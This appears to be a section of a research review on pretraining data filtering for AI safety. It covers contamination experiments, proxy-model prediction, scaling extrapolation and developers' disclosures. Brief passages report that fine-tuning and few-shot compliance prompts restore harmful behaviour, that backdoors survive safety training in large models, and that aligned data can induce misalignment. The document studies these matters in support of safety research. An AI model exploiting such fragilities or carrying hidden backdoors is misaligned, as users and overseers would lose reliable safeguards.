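The most thorough test of how much bad data matters comes from image generation. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on up to 8.6 million captioned images. The LlavaGuard classifier flagged 1.2% of the original collection as unsafe, in categories such as nudity, violence, weapons and hate. The researchers removed or duplicated those images to vary their share, and trained every model for the same number of steps. Each model then generated 10,000 images, 9,000 of them from prompts meant to elicit unsafe content.

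| Training images | Share unsafe | Number unsafe | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
| 7.9 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
| 8.2 million | 5.0% | 412,000 | 25.5% |
| 8.6 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% |

The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6% unsafe outputs in the large collection and 26.2% in the smaller one. All models trained for equally long, so those trained on a smaller collection saw each image more often. To test whether this repetition was the cause, Friedrich and colleagues trained a model with 0.6% unsafe images for twice as long. Its unsafe outputs rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%. A second run at three of the contamination levels gave results within 0.4 points of the first,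 so the differences between levels are unlikely to be chance.

With the 1,000 harmless prompts, about 1% of images were unsafe whatever the training data, so ordinary users would not notice a difference. With the adversarial prompts, removing every flagged image from the training data lowered the rate from 22.8% to 18.3%, with no measurable loss of image quality.

The paper's most surprising result is that 16.6% of outputs were still unsafe after unsafe images were filtered out of the training data. The filter might have missed some, so the researchers discarded every image that any of four classifiers flagged. This removed another 14.7% of the pool but lowered the rate of unsafe outputs only to 13.6%. Training on real photographs instead of synthetic images raised the rate to 23.1%. Some of the remaining unsafe outputs are due to the text encoder, a separate network that turns the prompt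 into numbers and had its own training data. Using an encoder trained to ignore unsafe meanings lowered the rate to 9.6%. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the image model can also assemble unsafe pictures from harmless parts. For example, a model trained on pictures of kitchen knives, frightened faces and red paint could probably combine them into a violent scene.

The measured rate of unsafe outputs also depends on the classifier. For the same model, the four classifiers gave rates between 9.2% and 19.3%, although all of them gave the lowest rate to the model with no unsafe training images.

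Friedrich and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on a small set of attractive photographs that all four classifiers considered safe. Every model became less safe. Among the models trained on about 8 million images, the cleanest one's rate of unsafe outputs rose by 8.7 points, from 16.6% to 25.3%, about where the model trained with 5% unsafe images had started. The rates for the others in that group rose by between 4.4 and 6.0 points, so the cleanest model kept a smaller advantage. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning made the pictures more realistic, and that classifiers more readily flag realistic pictures as unsafe. The high rate for the model pretrained on real photographs fits that explanation.

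Harmless-looking fine-tuning can also make language models worse for a different reason. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), models learned behaviour that was right in one context and then applied it where it was wrong. Training only on appropriate answers raised misaligned behaviour on questions of gender equality from 0.6–3.4%, depending on the model, to 29.2–51.1%. Checking training examples one at a time would not reveal this problem.

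### The hypothesis about knowledge and propensity

Maini and colleagues explain their results by suggesting that a model needs some understanding of harmful behaviour to avoid it, and Li and colleagues explain theirs similarly. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering harmful knowledge out of the training data made their models safer, so they propose that this explanation holds only for propensities, and that filtering works for knowledge that is precise and appears in few documents.

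The reasoning is plausible because a model cannot learn the details of a laboratory method from unrelated text such as recipes, but it can learn from almost any text that an answer usually follows a question. Complying with a harmful request is a case of that pattern, so after filtering removes the harmful examples, the model can still learn nearly the same thing from millions of harmless ones.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the idea on two of the 1.7-billion-parameter models from *Safety Pretraining*, one trained on ordinary data and one on data filtered to remove harmful text. They attacked both models in several ways and counted how often each complied with 250 harmful requests. After 1,218 steps of training on harmful requests with compliant answers, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the ordinary one. It was much more vulnerable to prompts that contained a few examples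 of compliance. Circuit breaking, which failed quickly against further training in the biology experiments, worked well here.

The results differ greatly from those for the biology models, but the kind of material removed is not the only difference between the two experiments. The biology models were four times the size, had a narrower filter and had no instruction tuning. The models from *Safety Pretraining* had also seen harmful requests during instruction tuning, after the filtering. O'Brien and colleagues warn against assuming that findings from such small models apply to large ones.

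### Where the hypothesis fits badly

Several results contradict the claim that filtering has little effect on propensities. Removing text about AI lowered misaligned choices by 14 points on one set of questions and 18 on the other, although those choices require no rare facts. Li and colleagues' unsteered models were less toxic when less of their training data was toxic. Coalson and colleagues' token suppression, described earlier, also made models much less toxic.

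These experiments measured models' default behaviour, whereas the results that support the hypothesis mostly come from models under attack or after further training. Both sets of results would better fit a narrower version of the hypothesis, in which filtering can change a model's default behaviour but a few examples are enough to teach the old behaviour again. Removing knowledge has a longer-lasting effect because an attacker has to supply the missing facts. This version still doesn't explain why Sam and colleagues' safe-only model was the least safe even before post-training.

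Adding data seems to have a longer-lasting effect than deletion alone. Adding rephrased pages, refusals and moral articles roughly halved compliance after the maths training, and the aligned documents still had a large effect after post-training. Neither result shows that the behaviour would persist if an attacker trained the model on harmful examples.

In the image experiments, nudity and sexual content in the outputs depended strongly on the share of unsafe training images, while hate and self-harm showed no consistent trend. Friedrich and colleagues explain this by saying that a model has to see nudity to draw it, whereas hate depends on what a scene means. This resembles the distinction between knowledge and propensity, but weapons don't fit it well. They are just as concrete as nudity and made up 37.5% of the unsafe images in the original collection, yet they accounted for only 0.8 of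 the 4.1 points by which those images raised unsafe outputs. Perhaps the safe images already contained enough similar objects. The models also weren't trained to refuse, so the tests don't separate what a model can draw from what it tends to draw.

The part of the hypothesis about knowledge also needs adjusting. Most pages in Rathi and Radford's corpus mentioned medicine, but token filtering still removed much of it. A filter's precision therefore seems to matter more than the rarity of the subject, provided the filter can find the relevant words. Their model trained with token removal also learned to refuse medical questions more readily than the unfiltered one, so a model doesn't always have to understand a subject to refuse questions about it.

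A direct test would remove a behaviour from one model's training corpus and a body of knowledge from another copy of the same corpus, then measure how much further training brings each one back. *Deep Ignorance* already provides an unfiltered model and one trained without the biology text. Another group would need to train only one more model of the same size, on the same corpus after removing a similar amount of text showing people complying with harmful requests. At the prices given earlier, that run would cost about $43,000. All three models would then need the same instruction tuning, and the attacks that try to restore the behaviour and the knowledge would have to use the same number of training examples.

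## Whether small training runs predict larger ones

Anyone who applies a filtering result from a small model to a frontier model assumes that the large model would respond to the data much as the small one did. AI companies make the same assumption when they choose training data. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a data team trains a small proxy model on each candidate dataset and recommends the dataset that produces the best proxy. Another team then trains the large target model on it. The teams usually don't train the target model on the rejected datasets, so they don't learn whether one of them would have produced a better model.

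Several research groups have tested whether small training runs predict larger ones by training both small proxy models and larger target models on every dataset they compared. To limit the compute required, they used targets that were also small, mostly with a billion parameters or fewer.

### Ranking 25 corpora

The largest of these studies is *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the Allen Institute for AI. It trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 corpora, 14 sizes from 4 million to about 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. It stopped the second and third runs early at every size except the largest. The corpora include well-known collections such as C4 and Dolma, as well as variants such as Dolma without its code or its Reddit posts, or a web corpus with a stricter quality filter.

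Magnusson and colleagues score a prediction by its decision accuracy:

decision accuracy = pairs of corpora ranked correctly / all pairs of corpora

The 25 corpora form 300 pairs. In each pair, the true winner is the corpus whose billion-parameter models have the higher average score on ten multiple-choice tests. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs in which the proxies pick the true winner, so guessing would give 50%. If the true order of four corpora is A, B, C, D and the proxies put them in the order B, A, C, D, they get five of the six pairs right, and the decision accuracy is 83%.

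The simplest method is to train one small model on each corpus and assume that the order will stay the same. With models of 150 million parameters, this picked the better corpus for the billion-parameter model about 80% of the time, or in roughly 240 of the 300 pairs. Every model trained on about 100 tokens per parameter, so a smaller model also needed fewer tokens:

- proxy: 6 × (1.52 × 10⁸ parameters) × (1.5 × 10¹⁰ tokens) ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP
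- target: 6 × (1.18 × 10⁹ parameters) × (10¹¹ tokens) ≈ 7.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP

The proxy therefore takes about 2% of the target's compute. At the H100 rental price used earlier, it costs $26 per corpus instead of $1,340.

Decision accuracy counts every mistake equally, including a wrong choice between two corpora that are almost as good as each other. The 60 or so wrongly ranked pairs probably include many of these close calls, where choosing the worse corpus would make little difference to a developer.

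### Why some tests are easier to predict

The proxies' success depended heavily on the test. For ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, models trained with a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute gave useful rankings. Useful rankings took much more compute for HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a short passage. SocialIQA, a test about social situations, was hard to predict at every size. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, rankings were better than chance only when they came from partly trained copies of the target models.

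Two properties of a test explain much of this: how far apart the corpora score on it, and how much a score changes when the run is repeated with another seed. At the billion-parameter size, the standard deviation between runs was as high as 2 percentage points for some corpora on most tests. If two corpora really differ by 2 points and every run has a standard deviation of 2 points, comparing one run on each would pick the better corpus only 76% of the time. With three runs on each, the figure rises to 89%. Many of the filtering studies described earlier trained only one model per dataset, so differences this small in their results are weak evidence.

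Small models are also easier to compare by the probability they give to correct answers than by accuracy. A model that is too weak for a test has to guess, so its accuracy is about the same whichever corpus it was trained on, but the probability it gives to the correct answers may still vary. When Magnusson and colleagues ranked proxies by this probability, decision accuracy exceeded 80% for MMLU, HellaSwag, the ARC tests and two programming tests, with 0.01% of the target's compute. On the programming tests, ranking the same small models by accuracy was little better than chance. Using probability did not help with two maths tests, and it lost its advantage as the proxies approached the target's size.

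This could be useful for safety research, where small models often fail the test altogether, as most of Rathi and Radford's did. The cloze test in *Deep Ignorance* already records the probability of each answer, so researchers could use those probabilities to rank filters with models too small to answer correctly. They would still need to check that the ranking held in a larger model.

### Extrapolating from several sizes

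Ranking proxies of one size will give the wrong answer if one corpus overtakes another as models grow. Researchers can try to predict this by training several sizes on each corpus and fitting a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's performance to its compute. Magnusson and colleagues did this in two steps. They first related compute C to the model's loss L on the test:

L = A / C^α + E

This formula is the power law from the filtering experiments with one added constant, E, the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. A second fitted curve, from loss to accuracy, is S-shaped because accuracy stays near the guessing level while loss is high, rises quickly as loss falls, and then levels off.

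Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of extrapolating from curves fitted across several model sizes. None predicted the better corpus more often than ranking the corpora at a single size with the same compute. Extrapolation can in principle detect that two corpora's trends will cross, which a single size would miss, but the fitted curves add their own errors. The researchers saw trends cross frequently and could not easily tell real crossings from noise.

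The same experiment indicates how well small runs predict the size of an effect. After fitting the standard version to every size except the largest, the researchers predicted the target's accuracy with an average error of 3.1 percentage points. This is a generous test because the smaller runs together take nearly 80% as much compute as the target. A filter's predicted effect is the difference between two such predictions. If their errors are independent, the error in the effect would typically be over 4 points, about half the 9-point drop that O'Brien and colleagues' filters caused on the robust biology questions.

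Extrapolation has sometimes worked across much larger gaps in compute. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites a project that accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from proxies trained with a thousandth of the compute. But a developer who can predict one model's performance well may still be unable to choose between two datasets, if the prediction error is larger than the difference in performance they produce.

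### A 175-fold gap in compute

In *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025), a group at MIT trained models of 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten datasets. Six came from single sources such as Wikipedia, books or scientific papers, and four came from data-selection methods. The researchers measured each model's loss on six collections of text and test questions, and checked whether the datasets that raised a small model's loss also raised a large one's.

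The small models mostly did predict the results of larger ones. The main comparison is between models of 57 million and 760 million parameters, a 175-fold gap in compute. (An appendix instead gives the smaller model 80 million parameters, which would make the gap 85-fold.) The two models' losses were closely correlated on most tests. This was true on HellaSwag even though the small models' answers were no better than guesses, which fits the *DataDecide* result about finer measures.

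The agreement was weaker on SQuAD, the reading-comprehension benchmark, and TriviaQA, the test of general knowledge. On both, it was weakest for the smallest proxy, which used 370 times less compute than the target. The weaker agreement on TriviaQA matters because, of the six benchmarks, it is the closest to the factual knowledge that a safety filter is meant to remove. Agreement on a benchmark's average score can also hide disagreement on individual questions. Small and large models responded similarly to the choice of data on most HellaSwag questions, but much less consistently on SQuAD questions.

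The ten datasets are also very different. One consists of documentation in Markdown, a formatting language, and another of the web pages that a selection method ranked as most harmful to performance. A model trained on either will probably predict ordinary prose badly at any size, and a few such extreme cases can produce a high correlation. Choosing between two versions of the same filter is harder, and these results are little evidence of how well a 57-million-parameter model would guide that choice.

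Khaddaj and colleagues also tested whether researchers can trace an image classifier's behaviour to its training data with a small model and apply the results to a large one. They used the linear datamodeling score, which measures how well attribution predicts the outcome of retraining. On ImageNet, the score fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 when they computed attributions with a model 1,000 times smaller than the target. This supports using a small model to save compute, but 0.21 is already a low score, and they did not repeat the test with language models.

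Training a 760-million-parameter language model on data selected by attribution raised its scores on SQuAD and LAMBADA well above those from random data, even when the attribution used a 125-million-parameter model. The gain began to shrink when the compute of the model used for selection fell to about a quarter of the larger model's.

### When the learning rate changes the winner

Both studies used the same training settings for every dataset at a given model size. Wang and colleagues argue that this is unfair, because each dataset has its own best settings and a developer will look for them before the main run. Datasets should then be compared by the best model each one gives after tuning.

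They showed the problem with two versions of the same web corpus, one with stricter removal of repetitive text. They trained 125-million-parameter models on both, with three seeds, at two similar learning rates that a practitioner might reasonably choose. The original corpus gave a lower loss and better test scores at the lower rate, but the stricter version did better on both measures at the slightly higher rate.

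The likely reason is visible in a single training step. The step moves the parameters against the gradient of the training loss, by a distance that depends on the learning rate η. For small steps, the change in loss on a separate validation text is approximately:

change in validation loss ≈ −η × a + ½ × η² × b

The first-order term contains a, the alignment between the training and validation gradients. If a is large, an update that lowers the loss on the training text also lowers it on the validation text. The second-order term contains b, which measures how sharply the validation loss curves upwards in the direction of the step. If b is large, a long step can overshoot the point where the validation loss is lowest.

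Suppose dataset A has a = 5 and b = 40, while dataset B has a = 4 and b = 10. At a learning rate of 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.048 and B by 0.0395, so A looks better. At a rate of 0.1, A lowers it by 0.30 and B by 0.35. The ranking reverses at η = 2 × (5 − 4) / (40 − 10), or about 0.067, because the second-order term grows with η² and the first-order term only with η.

This describes a single step, but a training run has thousands, so Wang and colleagues added up the alignment term over the first 2,000 steps of real runs. At low learning rates, the totals for a small and a large model correlated above 0.98 across datasets. At higher learning rates, the small model's total still predicted fairly well how the datasets ranked on the tuned large model, with a correlation of about 0.88. The small model's actual loss was a much worse predictor. This is good evidence that alignment is the part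 of the signal that carries over from small models to large ones.

### Training proxies at a very low rate

The remedy is a very low learning rate, which makes the second-order term in the formula almost disappear, so the ranking depends mainly on alignment. Wang and colleagues recommend rates of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ for language models, one or two orders of magnitude below the usual choice.

They tested this on 23 datasets that differed in their sources, quality filters and treatment of repeated text. For each dataset, they tuned the learning rate, batch size and weight decay of the target models, which had up to 1 billion parameters. The project took more than 20,000 training runs, counting both proxies and targets.

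They measured agreement by Spearman's rank correlation. For n datasets without ties, it is:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

A correlation of 1 means that the proxy and target rankings are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated. With the usual learning rates, the correlation was below 0.75. For 23 datasets, a correlation of 0.75 means that a dataset's place in the proxy ranking is typically nearly five places from its place in the target ranking. With a very low learning rate, the correlation between 125-million-parameter proxies and billion-parameter targets rose above 0.95, which means a typical error of about two places. The paper's text gives this low rate as 10⁻⁵, while the caption of the matching plot gives 10⁻⁶. Both are within the recommended range and far below the usual 3 × 10⁻⁴.

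Rank correlation and decision accuracy use different scales. If the scores follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.75 means ranking about 78% of pairs correctly, and 0.95 means about 90%. The result for the usual learning rates is therefore close to the 80% in *DataDecide*.

Wang and colleagues also measured how much a bad ranking could raise the target model's loss. They took the few datasets that the proxies ranked highest, found the best of those for the tuned target, and compared it with the best dataset overall. With proxies trained at the usual learning rates, the chosen dataset's validation loss could be more than 0.25 higher than that of the best dataset. With proxies trained at very low learning rates, the gap stayed small.

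The experiment is easier than a developer's real problem because the main validation text came from the Pile, an open collection of web pages, papers, code and books, and ten of the 23 datasets are mixtures made from the Pile. Those ten should be easy to rank with a method that rewards similarity to the validation text. This overlap can't explain the whole result, because rankings also improved on nearly all the separate types of text and on five general tests. The mathematical proof covers only random-feature models, which are much simpler than transformers.

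A more basic limitation of the remedy for safety research is that a proxy trained at such a low learning rate would probably be too weak to show whether the finished model refuses harmful requests, or how much further training would restore what the filter removed. Wang and colleagues point out that learning at these rates is too slow to be practical for training a finished model. The proxy might still show which filter leaves more text resembling dangerous biology papers, if researchers used such papers as the validation text.

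The same problem could affect filtering experiments. If a filtered corpus has a different best learning rate from the original, training on both at the same rate gives one of them an advantage. This probably matters little for large effects, such as the drop to chance accuracy on O'Brien and colleagues' cloze test, but it could easily matter for the small differences in general ability that researchers cite to show that a filter did no harm.

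### Unfiltered text with enough compute

One of Wang and colleagues' comparisons suggested that quality filters can remove too much: of six mixtures of higher- and lower-quality pages, the one with the largest share of low-quality pages produced the best model after tuning. The most striking reversal with scale comes from *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026), which asked whether a developer with enough compute should filter web text for quality at all.

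The researchers took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it. The table shows how much text remained in each.

| Filter | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|
| At least two common English words, such as "the" or "with" | 50.4% |
| Little repeated text | 45.3% |
| English only | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb, which combines these and similar rules | 13% |
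| DCLM-Baseline, which adds deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

Mohri and colleagues trained models of different sizes on each version, often repeating the text many times, and measured their loss on three collections of mostly clean English text. The unfiltered sample gave the highest loss of the six with little compute, but the lowest with the most compute. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, seemed unlikely ever to do better when trained on unfiltered text than on four of the filtered versions. Models with 330 million parameters or more did better when trained on unfiltered text than on any filtered version, once they had trained for long enough.

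The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, but a shortage of text doesn't seem to explain why its models did worse. When the researchers repeated that comparison with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline, more than the RefinedWeb version had, the unfiltered sample still did better.

This does not contradict *DataDecide*, because the two studies used different setups. Magnusson and colleagues gave each model a fixed number of tokens, so a better filter improved the text without reducing the amount of training. Mohri and colleagues started with a fixed pool of text, so every filter also made the dataset smaller. A strict filter can improve the average page and still discard pages that a large model would have learned from. Working from a fixed pool will become more common as developers use up the available text.

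Larger models were also harmed less when Mohri and colleagues added documents made of random strings to the training data. Documents with their words in random order helped a 330-million-parameter model once it had trained on about 11 billion tokens, even when they outnumbered real documents two to one. A shuffled sentence that mentions "France" and "Paris" still puts the two words near each other, so a model can learn that they are related.

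Mohri and colleagues explain the role of model size with a simple linear model trained on several unrelated tasks. If the model's rank, which is its capacity, is at least the number of tasks, it can learn them all without interference. If the rank is smaller, it can learn only some of them. Junk text would then behave like extra tasks, using up capacity that a large model can spare but a small one needs for the other tasks.

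### The extrapolation to 10³⁰ FLOP

Common Crawl is far larger than the sample. To estimate the result for DataComp-LM's 240-trillion-token pool, Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with pools of up to 10 billion tokens, using only the RefinedWeb filter because of the cost. For each pool and model size, they found the crossing point, the smallest number of training tokens at which the unfiltered model beats the best RefinedWeb model of the same size.

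The crossing came later as the pool grew. To reach it, a billion-parameter model needed about one pass through the 670-million-token pool, three passes through a pool of 2 billion tokens, and ten through a pool of 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes, and the 80-million-parameter model never reached it with the largest pool.

To turn these measurements into a forecast, the researchers had to decide how model size and training length would grow together. They tried two rules:

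- Train on 600 tokens per parameter, following the recent model DeepSeek V4.
- Go through the pool four times, because earlier research found that repeated text becomes less useful after about four passes.

For each model size, each rule gives a pool size at which training would end at the crossing point. For each rule, the researchers plotted the compute for that run against pool size, fitted a straight line on logarithmic scales, and extended it to 240 trillion tokens. Both lines gave roughly 10³⁰ FLOP.

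That is about 2,000 times the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP estimated for Grok 4, a figure Mohri and colleagues also use for today's frontier. At the H100 rental price used earlier, a run of that size would cost about $1.9 trillion. Mohri and colleagues call that much compute far from outlandish and cite a forecast of 10²⁹ FLOP runs by 2030, but those would still be ten times too small.

The agreement between the two lines is less reassuring than it looks. At 10³⁰ FLOP, the first rule implies a model of about 17 trillion parameters trained for 42 passes through the pool, while the second implies about 170 trillion parameters. Each line also has at most five points, one for each model size. The longest runs took two to three days on eight chips, or roughly 10²¹ FLOP, so the forecast extends to about a billion times the compute of the largest experiment. Mohri and colleagues mention other differences that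 could move the crossing, including the larger share of duplicate pages in the full pool and the growing amount of AI-generated text on the web.

The experiments are more informative than the forecast. They show that the order of two datasets can reverse as compute grows, so a developer who ranked these filters with a small model would have chosen badly for a larger one. They do not show that safety filters are pointless, because a safety filter is meant to make the model worse at something. Evidence that large models learn from the text that filters discard is therefore a reason to expect such a filter to matter. Losing text is also a smaller problem for a filter that removes 8% of documents than for one that removes 98% of tokens.

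The result does make incomplete filters more worrying. If a large model can learn from shuffled sentences, it may also piece together dangerous knowledge from the fragments a filter misses, as Rathi and Radford warned.

### General ability and safety outcomes

None of the four groups measured whether the choice of data made a large model safer. The table shows what they measured instead.

| Study | Datasets | Largest model | Measures |
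|---|---|---|---|
| Magnusson and colleagues | 25 | 1 billion parameters | Ten multiple-choice tests, plus maths and programming |
| Khaddaj and colleagues | 10 | 760 million | Loss on six collections of text and questions |
| Wang and colleagues | 23 | 1 billion | Loss on the Pile, plus five general tests |
| Mohri and colleagues | 6 | 7 billion | Loss on three collections of text, plus three general tests |

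Loss on ordinary text is the easiest outcome to predict, because it falls smoothly as models and datasets grow. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* notes that most scaling laws predict this loss, and that abilities that appear suddenly at some size are a problem for proxy experiments. Several safety outcomes could also appear suddenly. For example, a model too weak to carry out a long deception will pass a test for it regardless of its training data, so comparing small models would show no difference between the datasets.

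Safety outcomes are also measured after post-training, which none of these studies included. Two corpora might produce models that have the same loss but respond differently to refusal training, and the difference may appear only after further training, as it did in Maini and colleagues' experiments.

Evidence suggests that some safety effects change direction with model size. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), which collects results on how safety problems vary with scale, cites a case involving the "alignment tax", the loss of general ability that can result from training a model to be helpful and harmless. Reinforcement learning from human feedback lowered scores for models below about 10 billion parameters but raised them for models of 13 and 52 billion. A group that could train only models of up to 7 billion parameters would have wrongly predicted lower scores for the larger ones.

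Other results in the collection differ on how model size affects safety. Larger models need fewer examples of compliance in a prompt before they comply with harmful requests, and backdoors survive safety training best in the largest models. In one study, models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as their size increased from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters. Another study found no relation between size and resistance to attack within model families of 7 to 70 billion parameters. These comparisons vary model size but not pretraining data, so they can't show whether a data filter that works at one size will work at another.

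No study yet seems to have trained both small proxy models and larger target models on several corpora and checked how well the small models predict safety outcomes in the larger ones. Rathi and Radford come closest, but they filtered out medical text, and for most model sizes they could measure only loss.

### What a test of safety outcomes would need

Researchers could begin without training any models, because Magnusson and colleagues released theirs, along with copies saved during training. Another group could measure toxic language or knowledge of hazardous biology in all of them. The training corpora include Dolma with and without Reddit posts, and C4, whose makers filtered it with a list of toxic keywords. If the small models ranked the corpora by toxicity in the same order as the billion-parameter ones, that would be the first direct evidence that this kind of prediction works for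 a safety outcome. The models have had no post-training, so the test would cover only their default behaviour.

A fuller study would need corpora that differ in their safety filter, several model sizes, and at least two seeds for each combination. All the models would need the same post-training, followed by the same attacks, because filters that seem equally effective before an attack may not be afterwards. The researchers would also need to measure general ability, and to try more than one learning rate on the smaller models to check that the ranking of the filters doesn't depend on it. Ideally they would publish their prediction for the largest models before training them, so that they couldn't choose an extrapolation method after seeing which one fit.

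At the costs given earlier, one 6.9-billion-parameter model trained like those in *Deep Ignorance* costs $43,000, so eight models, covering four corpora with two seeds each, would cost roughly $344,000. Adding models of 412 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, with the same 80 tokens per parameter, would cost about $72,000 more. The total of about $416,000 excludes post-training, attacks and extra learning rates, and is somewhat less than the contract that paid for pretraining in *Deep Ignorance*.

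The real cost could be much higher. By the usual formula, the runs in *DataDecide* should have taken roughly 50,000 H100-hours, but the paper reports about 820,000, or $2.2 million at the same rental price. Part of the difference may come from small models using chips inefficiently and from the testing of more than 30,000 saved copies.

Four corpora are also very few for judging a ranking. There are only 24 possible orders, so a proxy that carried no information would still match the target's order about 4% of the time. Ten corpora would give 45 pairs to compare, and the target runs would cost about $142,000 with two seeds and 2.8-billion-parameter models. Models of that size might learn too little hazardous biology for any filter to make a measurable difference, so the researchers would have to train and test an unfiltered one first.

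## How frontier training data differs and what developers disclose

The filtering experiments described so far used public text, but Anthropic has run a similar experiment on its own pretraining data. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and training models from scratch on the rest.

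### Anthropic's filtering experiment

Chen and colleagues scored every document for harmfulness and deleted those above a threshold. They compared six kinds of classifier for the scoring. The most expensive was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large commercial model of the time, which judged documents against written rules. Another was a much smaller language model trained on labelled examples. A third method compared the probability that a model specialised in CBRN text gave to a document with the probability that a second model gave, and flagged the document if the specialist's was much higher. The cheapest methods were a simple word-based classifier and a list of hazardous names.

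The researchers had no labelled documents for comparing the classifiers, so they had language models write some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the harmless ones by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. A version without refusal training produced the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP. The measure was the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged documents that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful documents that the classifier flags. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.96 and the small model scored 0.94. The researchers used the small model to scan the whole corpus because running Sonnet on all of it would have cost too much. They also tried two additions to the small model, the list of names and a second check by Sonnet.

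They then trained models in pairs, one on unfiltered and one on filtered data. To give both the same number of examples, they drew the filtered set from a larger pool. O'Brien and colleagues had to repeat some text instead.

### Why the reduction is 33%

At the threshold that Chen and colleagues chose, filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP's multiple-choice questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so only the points above that reflect knowledge:

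reduction = (33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* lowered accuracy on the full WMDP biology test from 52.8% to 39.9%, a 46% reduction by the same formula.

The 33% reduction is imprecise because 8.7 points is a small base and each accuracy has a margin of 0.4 points. If those margins are standard errors, the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 44%. The researchers also tested several thresholds, and choosing one after seeing the results can make a filter look slightly better than it is.

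Chen and colleagues' unfiltered Anthropic model scored only 8.7 points above guessing, compared with about 28 points for O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model on the biology part of WMDP. The two groups may not have used the same questions, but the Anthropic model evidently knew little about the subject. Chen and colleagues give its size only as "medium". They therefore tested a frontier developer's data and classifiers, but probably on a model far below the frontier.

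Filtering at the chosen threshold caused no significant drop in general knowledge, ordinary chemistry and biology, prose, code or maths, though the maths results were noisy. Unlike the two academic studies, the experiment did not include further training on the removed subject, so it is unknown how quickly the model would relearn it.

### A classifier that failed on real documents

The filter that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second check did not reduce CBRN knowledge. The model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than the model trained on unfiltered data, even though Sonnet had been the best classifier on the synthetic documents.

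Chen and colleagues suspect that real pretraining documents differ too much from the synthetic ones, which were all answers to exam questions written by some version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model may be much better at judging answers in its own style than a patent, a forum thread or a badly scanned paper. The researchers also think harm is hard to define in a prompt, while a fine-tuned classifier can learn the boundary from examples.

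They read some of the real documents that their classifiers had flagged and found the intended kind of material in them. That checks precision but not recall. Measuring recall requires finding harmful documents among those the filter kept, which is laborious when they are rare. If one kept document in 10,000 is harmful, someone would have to read about 30,000 to find three.

A high F1 score on synthetic text is weak evidence that a filter works. Training one model on filtered data and another on unfiltered data is a much better test, but a developer is unlikely to pay for a second frontier model just to measure a filter.

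### What developers say about their filters

In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues complained that the frontier developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had begun to mention safety filtering in their reports without explaining exactly what they removed, how they removed it, how much they removed, or how they measured success. Rathi and Radford write that most frontier developers use basic data filtering for safety, and cite reports by OpenAI, Google and Meta as examples.

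OpenAI said in the model card for the open-weight model it released that month that it had filtered out harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing the CBRN filters from its earlier model GPT-4o. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes the passage. Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that companies keep the details of pretraining secret because of competition and worries about copyright.

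More recent descriptions are also brief. On its Transparency Hub website, Anthropic says it used "several data cleaning and filtering methods", including deduplication, for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) shows how much a willing developer can disclose. Beam is an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, 23.4 billion of them active per token. The report describes Reflection's quality filters at length. The English-language web data, for example, started at 101 trillion tokens. Removing near-duplicates left 47 trillion, simple rules left 15 trillion, and a classifier left 6.7 trillion. The report also covers how well the classifier agreed with quality judgements and how it affected models trained on the selected text.

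Reflection describes its safety filter in one paragraph, with no figures. It says it removed sensitive personal data and sexual and other "not safe for work" content, and that future filtering will include detection tailored to individual harms. It does not mention removing text on weapons or hazardous biology. The finished model correctly answered 52% of the text questions on a test of practical virology, where human experts scored 21.1%.

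The table applies O'Brien and colleagues' four questions to the most detailed recent documents. The two summaries, described below, are forms that European law requires.

| Document | What the developer removed | Method | Amount removed | Test of the filter's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' experiment | Text on CBRN weapons | Fine-tuned classifier | Not given | Paired models |
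| OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra | Illegal content, some personal data, piracy sites | Keywords, hashes, classifiers | Not given | Not given |
| Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 | Illegal content | "Filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking" | Not given | Not given |
| Reflection's report on Beam | Sexual content, personal data | "Automated filtering" | Not given | Not given |

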